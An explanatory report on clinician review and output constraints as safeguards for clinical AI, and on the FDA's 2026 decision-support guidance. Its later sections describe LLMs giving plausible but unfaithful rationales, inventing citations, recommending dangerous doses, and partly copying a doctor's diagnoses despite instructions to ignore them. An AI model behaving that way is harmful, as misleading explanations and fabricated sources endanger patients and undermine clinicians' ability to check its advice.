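# Clinician Review and Output Constraints as Safeguards for Clinical AI Software

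## What the two safeguards are and how each is meant to prevent harm

Clinical AI software uses AI or encoded rules to inform or carry out decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating illness. Some of it runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and generates free text in reply to a prompt. Much of it is simpler and uses a formula or a set of rules from a clinical guideline. Any of it can give wrong advice, and there are two main safeguards to keep that advice from harming someone. In independent review, a clinician checks each recommendation before acting on it. With an output constraint, the maker limits what the software can output. Much of the regulatory argument about these products is over how far a regulator can trust each safeguard and whether either is enough alone.

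Some of these products advise clinicians, while others instruct patients directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives two typical examples of software that advises clinicians in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One is a score that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test result. The other recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. UpDoc, a phone app that the FDA (2025) cleared for sale in December 2025, is for patients. Adults with type 2 diabetes report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms to it by voice, chat or manual entry, and it replies with instructions on how much insulin to take, which they follow at home.

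### How a software error reaches a patient

BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software*, which applies the international risk-management standard for devices to software, states that software is not itself a hazard. Software contributes to sequences of events that can end in harm, and much of managing its risks involves finding points at which to interrupt those sequences. The law firm DLA Piper (2024), summarising a draft from an international forum of device regulators, adds that the hazard is often incorrect information that leads the user to take the wrong next step.

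A wrong insulin dose is one example of the harm these safeguards are meant to prevent. Some hospitals now use software that imports a patient's glucose values from the laboratory system and suggests a dose to staff. *Hospital diabetes management (Update 2026)* (2026) lists GlucoTab in Europe and Glucommander in the United States. The calculation can be simple. The calculator in *New digital tool to facilitate subcutaneous insulin therapy orders* starts from 0.4 units of insulin per kilogram of body weight per day and adjusts for age, kidney and liver function, and steroid use.

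Suppose a patient weighs 80 kg and needs no adjustment. The right starting total is 0.4 × 80, or 32 units of insulin a day. But someone has typed the weight in pounds, 176, into a field that expects kilograms. The software multiplies correctly and displays about 70 units, more than twice the right amount. A doctor accepts the figure and orders it, a nurse gives the injections, and the patient's blood glucose falls too low, which is called hypoglycaemia. *Stakeholder Perspectives on an Inpatient Hypoglycemia Informatics Alert* lists outcomes of hypoglycaemia in hospital ranging from mild distress to arrhythmia, seizures and coma. The article attributes about half of hospital episodes to treatment, usually with insulin, which US safety bodies designate a high-alert medication.

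The two safeguards interrupt this sequence at different points. An output constraint acts after the calculation and before the result is displayed. The software rejects an implausible weight or withholds any dose above a set maximum, so the doctor never sees "70 units". Clinician review takes place after the dose is displayed and before it is ordered. The doctor checks the weight used to calculate the dose, finds 176 kg, looks at the patient and rejects the recommendation.

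Which safeguard works better here depends on the error. Some people do weigh 176 kg, so a weight limit that allows for every real patient would accept this entry, but a doctor at the bedside would be very unlikely to miss the mistake. If someone had typed 800 instead of 80, even the crudest range check would have caught it, on every shift and for every user.

Something similar to this example happened with the Omnipod 5 app, which controls an insulin pump, although the user was the patient and not a clinician. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, the 2023 versions for Android phones dropped the decimal point when a user changed a dose to less than one unit and left out the leading zero. A user who typed ".2" got 2 units, and one who typed ".20" could get 20, a hundred times the intended dose. Only the user could catch the error,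 by noticing it on the calculator screen or the confirmation screen. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries and no reported deaths. The FDA attributes the error to software design in its recall database.

### What counts as independent review

In an independent review, a clinician checks a recommendation and its basis before acting, without relying mainly on the software's answer. "Basis" is the term US law uses for what supports the recommendation, namely the patient data, sources, logic and validation evidence. The law exempts some decision support software from device regulation if it meets all four of a set of criteria. One of these includes the requirement that the clinician can "independently review the basis" and so does not "rely primarily" on the recommendation.

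Clinician review requires more than sign-off. A doctor who sees "70 units", finds that it sounds about right and clicks "accept" has put a clinician's name on the hospital record without making the patient any safer. To review the recommendation, the doctor has to look at the patient's weight and kidney function, consider how much the patient is eating, and form a view of the right dose that doesn't depend on the software's number. A fair test of a review is whether the doctor could have rejected the dose, given the information and time available.

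Monitoring after the event does not count either. A pharmacist who checks yesterday's insulin orders may well notice that pounds were confused with kilograms and protect the next patient, but the first patient has already received the 70 units.

A clinician who configures the software in advance is harder to classify. With UpDoc, a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the algorithm that adjusts the dose. The app's cloud service then computes each instruction from those settings, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Choosing the settings takes clinical judgement, arguably better judgement than a hurried click to approve a dose, but the clinician is judging a rule before the readings exist. The FDA's summary describes no step at which a clinician would approve a dose computed from a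 wrongly reported glucose value before the patient takes it. The settings can still protect that patient by limiting the software's output, as the maximum dose does, so in that role they are an output constraint.

### What counts as an output constraint

An output constraint is a limit built into the software on what it can output or do, whoever is using it. Simple examples are a cap on the dose and a block on calculating when a value is missing. UpDoc has a more elaborate constraint. According to the FDA, the app locks and directs the patient to seek medical attention if they report a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover. A constraint gives the same protection to a specialist and an exhausted trainee, and neither has to read anything for it to work.

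Warnings, disclaimers and instructions are not output constraints, because they leave the output unchanged and rely on the user to treat it with care. *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose* (Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues, 2015) examined 46 calculators found in app stores in 2013, and its results show the difference. Eleven of the apps flagged extreme input values with a message or a colour, but only one blocked the calculation. Two apps capped the dose, and two only coloured doses above 20 units, which a patient could still inject.

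Disclaimers provided even less protection. Of the 46 apps, 27 carried one, and ten of those urged users to apply judgement before accepting a dose. Only 14 apps documented the formula, so most users had little basis for judging the dose. Huckvale and colleagues also distinguished between input and output errors, a distinction that bears on both safeguards. Users can sometimes catch input errors by double-checking what they typed. Output errors, where the software gives a wrong dose even though every entry is right, "may only be effectively addressed through changes to the software."

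These are old apps, but the pattern has carried over to LLMs. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, tested "AI Doctor", a GPT-4 chatbot in a blood pressure app with an estimated five million downloads. When first opened, the app displays a notice that it is no substitute for professional medical advice. The testers then described chest pain, breathlessness, anxiety and nausea after a long-haul flight, which can be signs of a blood clot in the lung and call for immediate medical attention. Despite the disclaimer, the chatbot gave a dangerous answer, suggesting jet lag and recommending rest, fluids and light exercise.

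In the Omnipod recall, the maker, Insulet, used first an instruction and then a constraint. On 30 November 2023 it wrote to customers and asked them always to confirm the dose on the screen. The letter did not fix the fault, so safety still depended on users checking the screen. A week later Insulet released a corrected version, and from 20 December the old app would not run until the user had updated it. That lockout was an output constraint in the strict sense, because it worked whether or not customers remembered the letter.

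### What each safeguard depends on

Review works only if the clinician has the time, competence and information to find the error, and is willing to disagree with the software. The FDA treats the time condition most strictly. It considers a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have enough time, and its examples of reviewable software all describe a clinician with "sufficient time and training". Even a skilled clinician will not catch a mix-up between pounds and kilograms if the screen shows the dose without the weight.

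Willingness to disagree is the hardest of these conditions to observe from the outside. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, works against it and can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or miss what the system did not flag. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, a 2017 trial of insulin-dosing software in intensive care, reported 147 major overrules by staff, equal to 0.70% of glucose measurements. That rate could mean that the software was nearly always right or that staff seldom questioned it. More tellingly, the report classed only 14 of the 147 overrules as justified. Disagreement protects the patient only when the clinician is right, so a clinician who is willing to disagree but lacks competence could make matters worse.

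A constraint does not burden the user in this way, but it depends heavily on the manufacturer, who has to foresee the hazard. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on device risk management, manufacturers are expected to consider "reasonably foreseeable sequences or combinations of events", as quoted in Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management IEC 62304*. How much that covers depends on who assesses the risks. Many of the developers who answered Huckvale and colleagues described their insulin calculator as a personal project, often for a relative or friend. Thirteen apps treated a missing glucose reading as zero, and six did not reduce the recommended mealtime dose when the patient's glucose was already below target. A diabetes nurse would have predicted the second hazard, but others are less obvious. American apps required the carbohydrate ratio in one form, and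 most German apps required the inverse. A user who mixes them up always gets too much insulin, and a developer who knows only one convention has little reason to add a check for the other.

The software must also be able to recognise the hazard from the data it has. A calculator with no earlier weight for comparison cannot distinguish a mistaken entry of 176 kg from a correct one. A limit tight enough to catch every such mistake would also harm large or insulin-resistant patients by blocking their correct doses. The maker can at least state a numerical limit exactly. There is no equally simple rule for determining whether "probably jet lag" in an LLM's free text is a sound answer or a lethal one.

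### What it means for software to be a device

Whether the law requires either safeguard depends first on whether the software is a medical device. In the EU, and similarly in the United States, that covers software whose manufacturer intends it for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment of disease, as Freyer and colleagues explain. The definition depends on intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients for which the manufacturer offers the product. Under the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, a US device manufacturer must register its establishment and list its devices. Most moderate-risk (Class II) devices need a premarket notification, or 510(k), showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Most high-risk (Class III) devices need premarket approval, which includes clinical data. The manufacturer must also run a quality management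 system covering design and manufacture, follow labelling rules, and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions in which the device may have played a part.

Device status does not guarantee that anyone has tested the product's effect on patients. The FDA cleared UpDoc as a Class II device based on its equivalence to an earlier insulin-dosing system, supported by software documentation and usability studies, and the agency's summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable." Device status does not always require a review before sale either, since most devices in the lowest class (Class I) and some in Class II are exempt from premarket notification. It does provide a way to report harm. None of the 46 insulin calculators appeared to have completed even the minimum registration and labelling steps, and Huckvale and colleagues worried that harm from such apps would therefore go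 undetected. Makers have a strong commercial interest in keeping their products outside the device definition where the law allows it. Since Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016, US law has excluded certain software that supports clinicians from that definition, provided, among other conditions, that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

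## The US legal test: software whose basis a clinician can review

Congress placed this exclusion in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the statute under which the FDA regulates devices. It applies to software functions and not to whole products, so one product can combine a function that is a device with one that is not. The FDA's name for a function that qualifies is "Non-Device CDS", short for clinical decision support. As the FDA explains in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, a function has to meet all four of these criteria:

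1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as ECG leads.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support a health care professional, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
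4. The maker intends it to enable that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, and does not intend them to rely primarily on the recommendations when deciding about a patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the data that go into the software. A single blood glucose result from the laboratory counts as medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. A radiologist's written report is medical information, but the scan itself is an image. Software that reads scans or ECG traces is therefore a device, even if a clinician could easily follow its reasoning. The FDA accepts that one sample and continuous sampling lie on a continuum, and it relies partly on examples to mark the boundary. Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern, but hourly readings of heart rate and blood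 oxygen do, as does a series of troponin blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours.

Criteria 3 and 4, which concern the advice and the person who receives it, bring clinician review into the law. The FDA allows that person to be anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists, social workers and technologists.

Congress limited the exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review. Software that meets the statutory criteria for Class III, the highest-risk class, remains a device even if it passes all four tests, as does certain software for manufacturing and transfusing blood. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also return a software function to device regulation if the Secretary finds it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This requires a final order, issued after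 notice and a comment period.

### What the FDA recommends for Criterion 4

The statute does not define "independently review". An early commentary, FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone Software Products Used In Healthcare*, argued that clinicians would need enough transparency to see the clinical grounds for a recommendation, but that the phrase could not mean understanding the software's code. It added that the FDA would have to work out how makers should provide that transparency.

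The FDA now recommends that the maker state the product's purpose, which professionals should use it and which patients it is for. The maker should also identify the input data and explain how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need.

The maker should then describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. This includes the general approach, such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel or a statistical model, and the data behind the algorithm, so that clinicians can judge whether the patients studied resemble their own. The maker should also give the results of validation studies and identify any patient groups in whom the algorithm is untested or performs unevenly.

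Finally, the output should give the clinician relevant information about the individual patient, including unknowns such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. All of this also applies to complex and proprietary software, although a maker can take a different approach if it enables the same review.

The patient-specific information matters most for catching an error in a single case. Even an excellent explanation of the algorithm would not have revealed the mix-up between pounds and kilograms in the insulin example, because the algorithm was working properly.

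Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in the material available to the clinician. In both, the software uses the patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies, then produces a prioritised list of treatments. One product lists chemotherapy drugs and satisfies Criterion 4 because the clinician gets the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the basis of the ranking and a note of which studies best match the patient. The other lists treatments for depression and fails because its maker does not supply the full reports, and the software does not identify the best-matching studies or the relevant warnings from the labelling. The FDA does not indicate that either list is more accurate.

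A large training set does not make up for missing detail. The FDA describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. This software is a device because the clinician cannot tell which parts of the medical record it used or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The maker also gives too little detail about the development and validation data for the clinician to judge whether the results would hold for other patients.

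### What the maker has to show

Criterion 4 depends on what the maker intends the software to enable, so a maker can meet it without showing that clinicians review the recommendations, or that they catch the wrong ones when they do. The FDA recommends that makers describe how the algorithm performed in validation studies, but it does not ask them to measure how clinicians perform when using it. The closest it comes is to say that in some cases developers "may need to perform usability testing" to evaluate whether a product meets Criterion 4. It does not name those cases or set a pass mark.

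The chemotherapy software could therefore qualify even if most of its users ordered the top drug on the list without opening a study. The law secures an opportunity to review, and whether a clinician takes it depends on the hospital, the workload and the clinician.

Writing the test this way is practical because a maker needs to know whether its product is a device before selling it, when it has no record of how clinicians behave with it. A maker could still run a usability test before sale that includes some deliberately wrong recommendations among the right ones, but the FDA has chosen not to make this a general expectation.

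Developers assess their own software against the criteria and usually don't need anyone outside the company to confirm that it qualifies, because a function that is not a device needs no device clearance. DLA Piper (2026) warns that misreading the criteria can have significant commercial and enforcement consequences.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA published final guidance on the criteria in September 2022, revised it on 6 January 2026, and reissued the revision with a minor correction on 29 January. None of these documents is binding. The revision changed how the FDA interprets the four criteria and what it chooses to enforce, but the criteria themselves are set by statute and stayed the same.

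| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical use | Fails Criterion 3 and Criterion 4 | Fails Criterion 4, although some examples still cite both |
| Level of automation and automation bias | Main discussion under Criterion 3 | Discussion under Criterion 4 |
| A single specific recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails Criterion 3, but with enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria |
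| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails Criterion 3 | No general statement, and several scores appear as examples of enforcement discretion |
| Description of the algorithm | Logic or methods | General approach, in detail suited to the user |

Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) lists four conditions that the FDA read into Criterion 3 that year. One barred time-critical use, and another barred any specific output or directive. The FDA justified both by citing automation bias, arguing that a clinician in a hurry has no time to consider other information, and that a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it than one who sees a list. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA keeps the argument about time but moves it to Criterion 4. It drops the argument about single answers without explaining why.

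Urgent use already failed Criterion 4 in 2022, so it is slightly overstated to say that the time-critical rule "moved". Two days after the January release, National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) pointed out that time-critical use still appeared under Criterion 3 and suggested that this was an oversight. In a correction on 29 January, the FDA removed such references from its discussion of Criterion 3, but several of its examples of devices still cite both criteria, including software that alerts staff to sepsis or stroke. This makes no difference to the maker of a sepsis alert, because software that fails either criterion is a device.

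The change may still strengthen the FDA's legal position. None of the four criteria mentions urgency, and critics of the 2022 guidance objected that the FDA had added its own condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The rule follows fairly naturally from the statute's wording under Criterion 4, because a clinician who has no time cannot review the basis for a recommendation. Covington adds that the FDA has still not defined which decisions are time-critical.

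The treatment of single recommendations changed more. Under enforcement discretion, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements, even though the product may legally be a device. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Cooley writes that such software can now count as non-device CDS, but this goes further than the FDA's text, in which a specific output still fails Criterion 3. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger wonder why the FDA did not just read Criterion 3 more broadly. They note that developers get the same result for now, but the FDA can still withdraw its enforcement discretion.

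The discretion applies only where only one option is clinically appropriate. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the FDA still expects a list of the appropriate options but accepts that some lists have only one item. The FDA still intends to regulate software as a device if it shows one option and leaves out other reasonable ones.

The FDA does not explain how a maker should establish that there is only one reasonable option. The closest it comes to a standard is an example in which diagnostic software may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Another example seems looser because it covers software that recommends one specific antibiotic, even though for many infections a doctor could reasonably choose among several.

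### One risk score with two legal outcomes

The FDA's example of a cardiovascular risk score shows how the criteria work together. The software uses blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises in heart failure. Both are single measurements, so the software meets Criteria 1 and 2 because it works on medical information and not on a signal or pattern.

Criterion 3 is the difficult one, because the software gives a health care professional one specific output, which in 2022 would have made it a device. The FDA now lists it as a case for enforcement discretion, though it is a little unclear how "only one option" applies to a risk score, since a percentage is not a choice among treatments. The discretion depends on the software meeting the other criteria, so under Criterion 4 the maker still has to enable the clinician to review the basis of the score. A doctor who sees a high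 score at a routine appointment has time to do that, and can repeat the blood pressure reading, ask whether the patient has really stopped smoking, and decide that the score is too high.

Now suppose the software uses the same data to predict the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The FDA treats this version as a device and intends to regulate it. The agency does not name the criterion that fails, but the time-critical rule is the obvious explanation. A doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack by tomorrow has to act quickly and is unlikely to study the validation data first. Because the software fails Criterion 4, it does not qualify for enforcement discretion either. The software could be as accurate over 24 hours as over the longer period and still be a device, because the clinician has less time to check its prediction.

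The original long-range score allows more time, but it also becomes a device that the FDA intends to regulate if the maker adds genomic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not say how long a prediction window has to be. Its other examples settle only the extremes. The FDA exercises enforcement discretion for software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, since staff use it to plan ahead, but not for software that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements so that staff can escalate care at once. The FDA gives no prediction window for software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure, yet classes it as time-critical.

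### Why an output constraint does not earn the exclusion

A maker can take software out of device regulation by making its basis reviewable, if the software also meets the other three criteria. No output constraint alone has that effect, because the criteria do not include a maximum dose, a block on calculating with missing data, or a rule that the software must withhold an answer outside its competence. Even if a maker built all three into a hospital insulin calculator and proved that they never fail, the legal test would still be whether the calculator takes the right kind of data, advises a professional without directing them, and lets that professional review the basis of the dose.

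Criterion 3 restricts the form of the software's advice but not how dangerous that advice can be. The FDA accepts a list of options, a prioritised list or a list of next steps, but not a specific output or directive. This can count against a maker who narrows the output for safety. Suppose the insulin calculator can display only one starting dose, taken from a hospital protocol, so that no unusual dose can appear. This removes many possible errors but also brings the software closer to a directive. A version that listed several doses, including a poor one, would fit Criterion 3 more easily. The 2026 policy eases this problem only if just one dose is clinically appropriate, and with insulin a doctor could often defend more than one.

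Constraints can help indirectly by keeping a product within the criteria. Hardian Health discusses OpenEvidence, which uses an LLM to answer clinicians' medical questions. Users can type almost anything into such a tool, including a question about a specific patient, and may get a single, specific diagnosis, which may not meet Criterion 3. A constraint that prevented such answers would bring the product closer to the exclusion. The product would still need to meet Criterion 4, and it is difficult to determine whether a clinician can review the basis of an LLM's answer.

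Neither clinician review nor output constraints change the legal status of software that advises patients. The exclusion covers only recommendations to health care professionals, so the FDA classes software that advises patients or caregivers as a device. One FDA example is a calculator that patients use to work out their own insulin dose before a meal. It fails Criterion 3 because the user is not a professional, and Criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical. UpDoc also instructs patients, so its maximum dose and lockout could not have kept it out of device regulation.

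Covington notes that the FDA's drafts before 2022 proposed enforcement discretion for some consumer-facing software, but the agency left this out of the 2022 guidance and did not restore it in 2026. Some products for patients can still escape enforcement under other FDA policies, such as its guidance on mobile medical applications.

### How much the 2026 guidance loosens

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Lawyers who advise device makers disagree about how far it does so. DLA Piper calls it "a notable departure" from the earlier guidance, and Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA now reads the exclusion more broadly. Covington does not see a fundamental shift toward deregulation, since the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute and many of its policies. Cooley takes a middle position. It considers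 the change on single recommendations significant, but thinks the FDA has mostly reframed what it had said before.

Much of this disagreement depends on the product. The maker of a long-range risk score faced full device regulation under the 2022 guidance and may now be able to sell the score without it. Almost nothing has changed for the maker of a sepsis alert, a scan reader or an insulin app for patients. LLM developers have learned little from the new guidance. Makary's announcement was about AI, but the guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" only as one example of a method that a maker might describe.

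The revision also relaxes the disclosure recommendations under Criterion 4. Gonzalez and Newberger considered the 2022 recommendations almost impossible to meet, partly because makers could not easily do so without revealing proprietary information. The FDA now asks for a summary of the general approach, "at a level of detail appropriate for the intended user", and wants makers to avoid information overload by putting the facts most relevant to the decision first. This could improve review, because a busy doctor is more likely to read a short summary than a technical appendix. It also leaves more to the maker's judgement about what a doctor needs to know.

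Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the revision but ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if makers have not validated them properly. Under enforcement discretion, the FDA does not check that validation before sale, which leaves clinicians to judge the software from the maker's own account of it. The FDA did not seek public comment before making these changes, so it did not have to answer such objections before the policy took effect.

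### The complaint that the FDA reads the statute too narrowly

Many critics think the FDA has claimed authority over more software than Congress left to it. The dispute goes back to a 2019 draft guidance, which sorted software partly by whether it "drives" or merely "informs" a clinician's decisions. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that commenters had objected that this risk-based framework violated the Cures Act. In his account, the FDA realised it could not defend the framework, devised a new reading of the statute and went straight to final guidance. He called the results "nonsensical conclusions about what statutory language means".

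In February 2023 Thompson prepared a petition for the Clinical Decision Support Coalition asking the FDA to rescind the 2022 guidance and amend it. The coalition's stakeholders include software developers, patient advocates, clinical societies, care providers and payers, according to Healthcare IT News' *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*. MedTech Dive reports that the petition's main requests included letting software recommend a single diagnosis or treatment and not automatically treating software as a device because a decision is urgent. Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, submitted a second petition that July, as McCarty (2023) reported in *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*. However, Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, and Mayo Clinic told MedTech Dive that they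 found the clarity of the 2022 guidance helpful.

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, made a broader case against the 2022 guidance in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (Gottlieb, 2025). He argued that AI is most useful inside the electronic medical record, where it can combine notes, test results and imaging reports. He feared the FDA would treat any such tool as a device because it draws on many sources and clinicians are likely to accept its analysis. One AI function might then make the whole record system a device, and developers would leave the function out to avoid the cost. He may overstate the risk to the whole system, since the FDA regulates by function and has a separate policy for products that mix device and non-device functions.

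Gottlieb proposes that the FDA focus on how software presents its analysis rather than on how clinicians use it. Tools that inform clinicians without making autonomous decisions could be sold without premarket review if they met FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then use evidence from practice to verify that the tools improve medical decisions. His proposal is more permissive before sale than current policy, but it would eventually require evidence about clinicians' decisions, which Criterion 4 does not.

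Critics also attack the FDA's evidence. Cooley objects that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, written before smartphones were widespread. One paper is thin support for a policy that affects so many medical products. Clinicians may still have the bias, though, and experiments with clinicians are better evidence of that than the age of one paper.

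The Coalition got much of what it wanted on single recommendations in the 2026 revision, though as a matter of enforcement rather than law, and almost nothing on urgent decisions. That seems about right given the wording of the statute. The FDA's rule on single recommendations was always hard to derive from the text. Covington suggests that the agency relied heavily on the plural "recommendations" in Criterion 3, but a clinician can review the basis of one recommendation at least as easily as the basis of five. The time-critical rule has firmer support, because a clinician who must act within minutes cannot independently review much, however good the documentation is.

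## What a clinician needs in order to check a recommendation

Criterion 4 requires makers to let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation. Depending on the software, clinicians can review the steps of a guideline rule, the weights of a statistical model, or an LLM's written explanation.

Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, describes a hypothetical six-month-old weighing 7 kg with a urinary tract infection, fever and early kidney impairment. The doctor wants a dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing and the kidneys if the dose is too high. Suppose the hospital's protocol sets 5 mg per kilogram once a day, or 35 mg for this infant, with a longer gap between doses when the kidneys are slow to clear the drug.

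### A guideline rule

The simplest software would encode that protocol as a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. It could display every step. The infant has a urinary infection with fever, so the drug is gentamicin. The weight is 7 kg, so the dose is 5 × 7 = 35 mg. A blood test suggests kidney impairment, so the next dose comes later than usual. The doctor can question the diagnosis, weigh the infant again, redo the multiplication and check the blood test limit against the printed protocol.

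These checks are useful because the steps on the screen are the ones that produced the answer. If the recommendation is wrong, a step is wrong or something was left out, and omissions are easier to spot in a full list. A doctor who remembers that the infant's last urine culture grew bacteria resistant to gentamicin can see that none of the steps involves earlier cultures. The display cannot show whether the protocol itself is sound, but the doctor can look up who wrote it and what evidence it is based on.

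### A statistical risk model

A more advanced product might estimate the chance that the bacteria are resistant to gentamicin and recommend the drug only if that chance is below 10%. In logistic regression, a common method for such models, each input adds a fixed amount, called its weight, to the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose the model gives this infant an 8% chance of resistance, and the clinician notices that the record omits a course of antibiotics last month. If recent antibiotics have a weight of 0.7, they roughly double the odds, since e^0.7 is about 2. The odds rise from 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, to about 0.174, which is a probability of about 15%. The software should no longer recommend gentamicin. Seeing the inputs lets the clinician find the omission, and also seeing the weights lets them work out whether it matters.

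However, the doctor cannot tell from this infant's case whether 0.7 is the right weight. Even finding resistant bacteria would not prove the model wrong, because if its predictions are accurate, about 8 of every 100 infants with a predicted risk of 8% will have resistant bacteria. The doctor has to rely on the validation evidence to judge the weights, and that evidence can mislead if it includes only an overall result.

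In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated their model, which recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared its recommendations with what clinicians had done for 6,928 patients whose data was not used to train the model. The estimates favoured the model overall, but its advantage fell significantly, and may have reversed, among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and those whose plausible treatments varied widely. A doctor who knew only the overall result would have had no reason to trust the model less in these complex cases, where doctors most want help.

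Many newer models are neural networks, which have too many weights for anyone to read, but makers can display a summary instead. AICare, which Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, charts a patient's risk over successive visits, lists the factors that most influenced the prediction, and compares the patient's results with those of similar patients. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians worked on cases with and without it. With AICare they reported less mental effort and more confidence, but they were about as accurate as without it, though the study was too small to rule out a modest gain. More confidence without more accuracy is worrying if the display is meant to help clinicians find errors. Senior clinicians used the display to challenge the prediction, while junior ones used it more to organise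 their own analysis.

### A large language model

In Xu's scenario, the doctor consults an LLM built into the hospital's systems. The LLM correctly extracts the infant's age and weight but recommends a fixed dose of the kind given to adults, such as 240 mg. It gives a plausible rationale and cites a nonexistent paediatric dosing table. The doctor, short of time, approves the order, and the infant suffers kidney and hearing damage.

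On the screen, the LLM's recommendation looks much like the guideline rule's, with correct patient data, a reason and a source. Xu objects that the resemblance is superficial. The LLM generates text piece by piece from a probability distribution, which no clinician could usefully inspect. Its explanation comes from the same process and need not describe how it arrived at the dose, so a doctor could find the explanation convincing and still not know the basis for the dose.

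Citations have a similar weakness. Some LLM products retrieve documents and cite them, but Xu notes that a citation may be invented, or may be real but not support the claim. The second failure is harder to catch because a doctor who confirms that the article exists will be reassured, and only reading the relevant passage would expose the problem. Xu bases this argument on how LLMs work and does not report how often either failure occurs.

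An earlier experiment shows that an explanation can persuade doctors without describing how a diagnosis was reached. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) took diagnoses that doctors had entered in patients' records and asked GPT-3.5 to explain why each one fitted the patient's complaints. The LLM had not made any of these diagnoses, so its explanations could not have described how the doctors reached them. Three experienced doctors judged nearly 500 diagnoses with and without the explanations, and all three accepted more with them. One went from accepting 414 to 455. At least two of the three found errors in 5% of the explanations they reviewed, and at least one found errors in 30%, so error detection depended heavily on the reviewer. The most common faults included invented symptoms and invented links between symptoms and diseases.

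Some of the added agreement may have been correct, since the diagnoses came from doctors who knew more about the patients. The experiment also used an old LLM, but a newer trial found a different gap between what an LLM presents and what shaped its answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 to analyse cases independently of the doctor. In one arm, doctors pasted in their own provisional diagnoses with the case, and the LLM had instructions to disregard them.

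The LLM sometimes partly copied the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the LLM had answered first. The sample is small and the analysis was done after the trial, but the gap is large. A doctor reading such a list would find clinical reasons for each diagnosis and could easily mistake the copied diagnoses for confirmation.

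### Checking the answer without knowing the model's internals

A good reply to Xu's objection is that a doctor does not need to know how the LLM arrived at 240 mg to see that it is wrong. The doctor can weigh the infant, open the protocol, multiply 7 by 5 and get 35 mg. This check works even if the LLM's rationale was unfaithful or it gave none. Clinicians treat advice from colleagues the same way, since they cannot inspect a colleague's thought process either.

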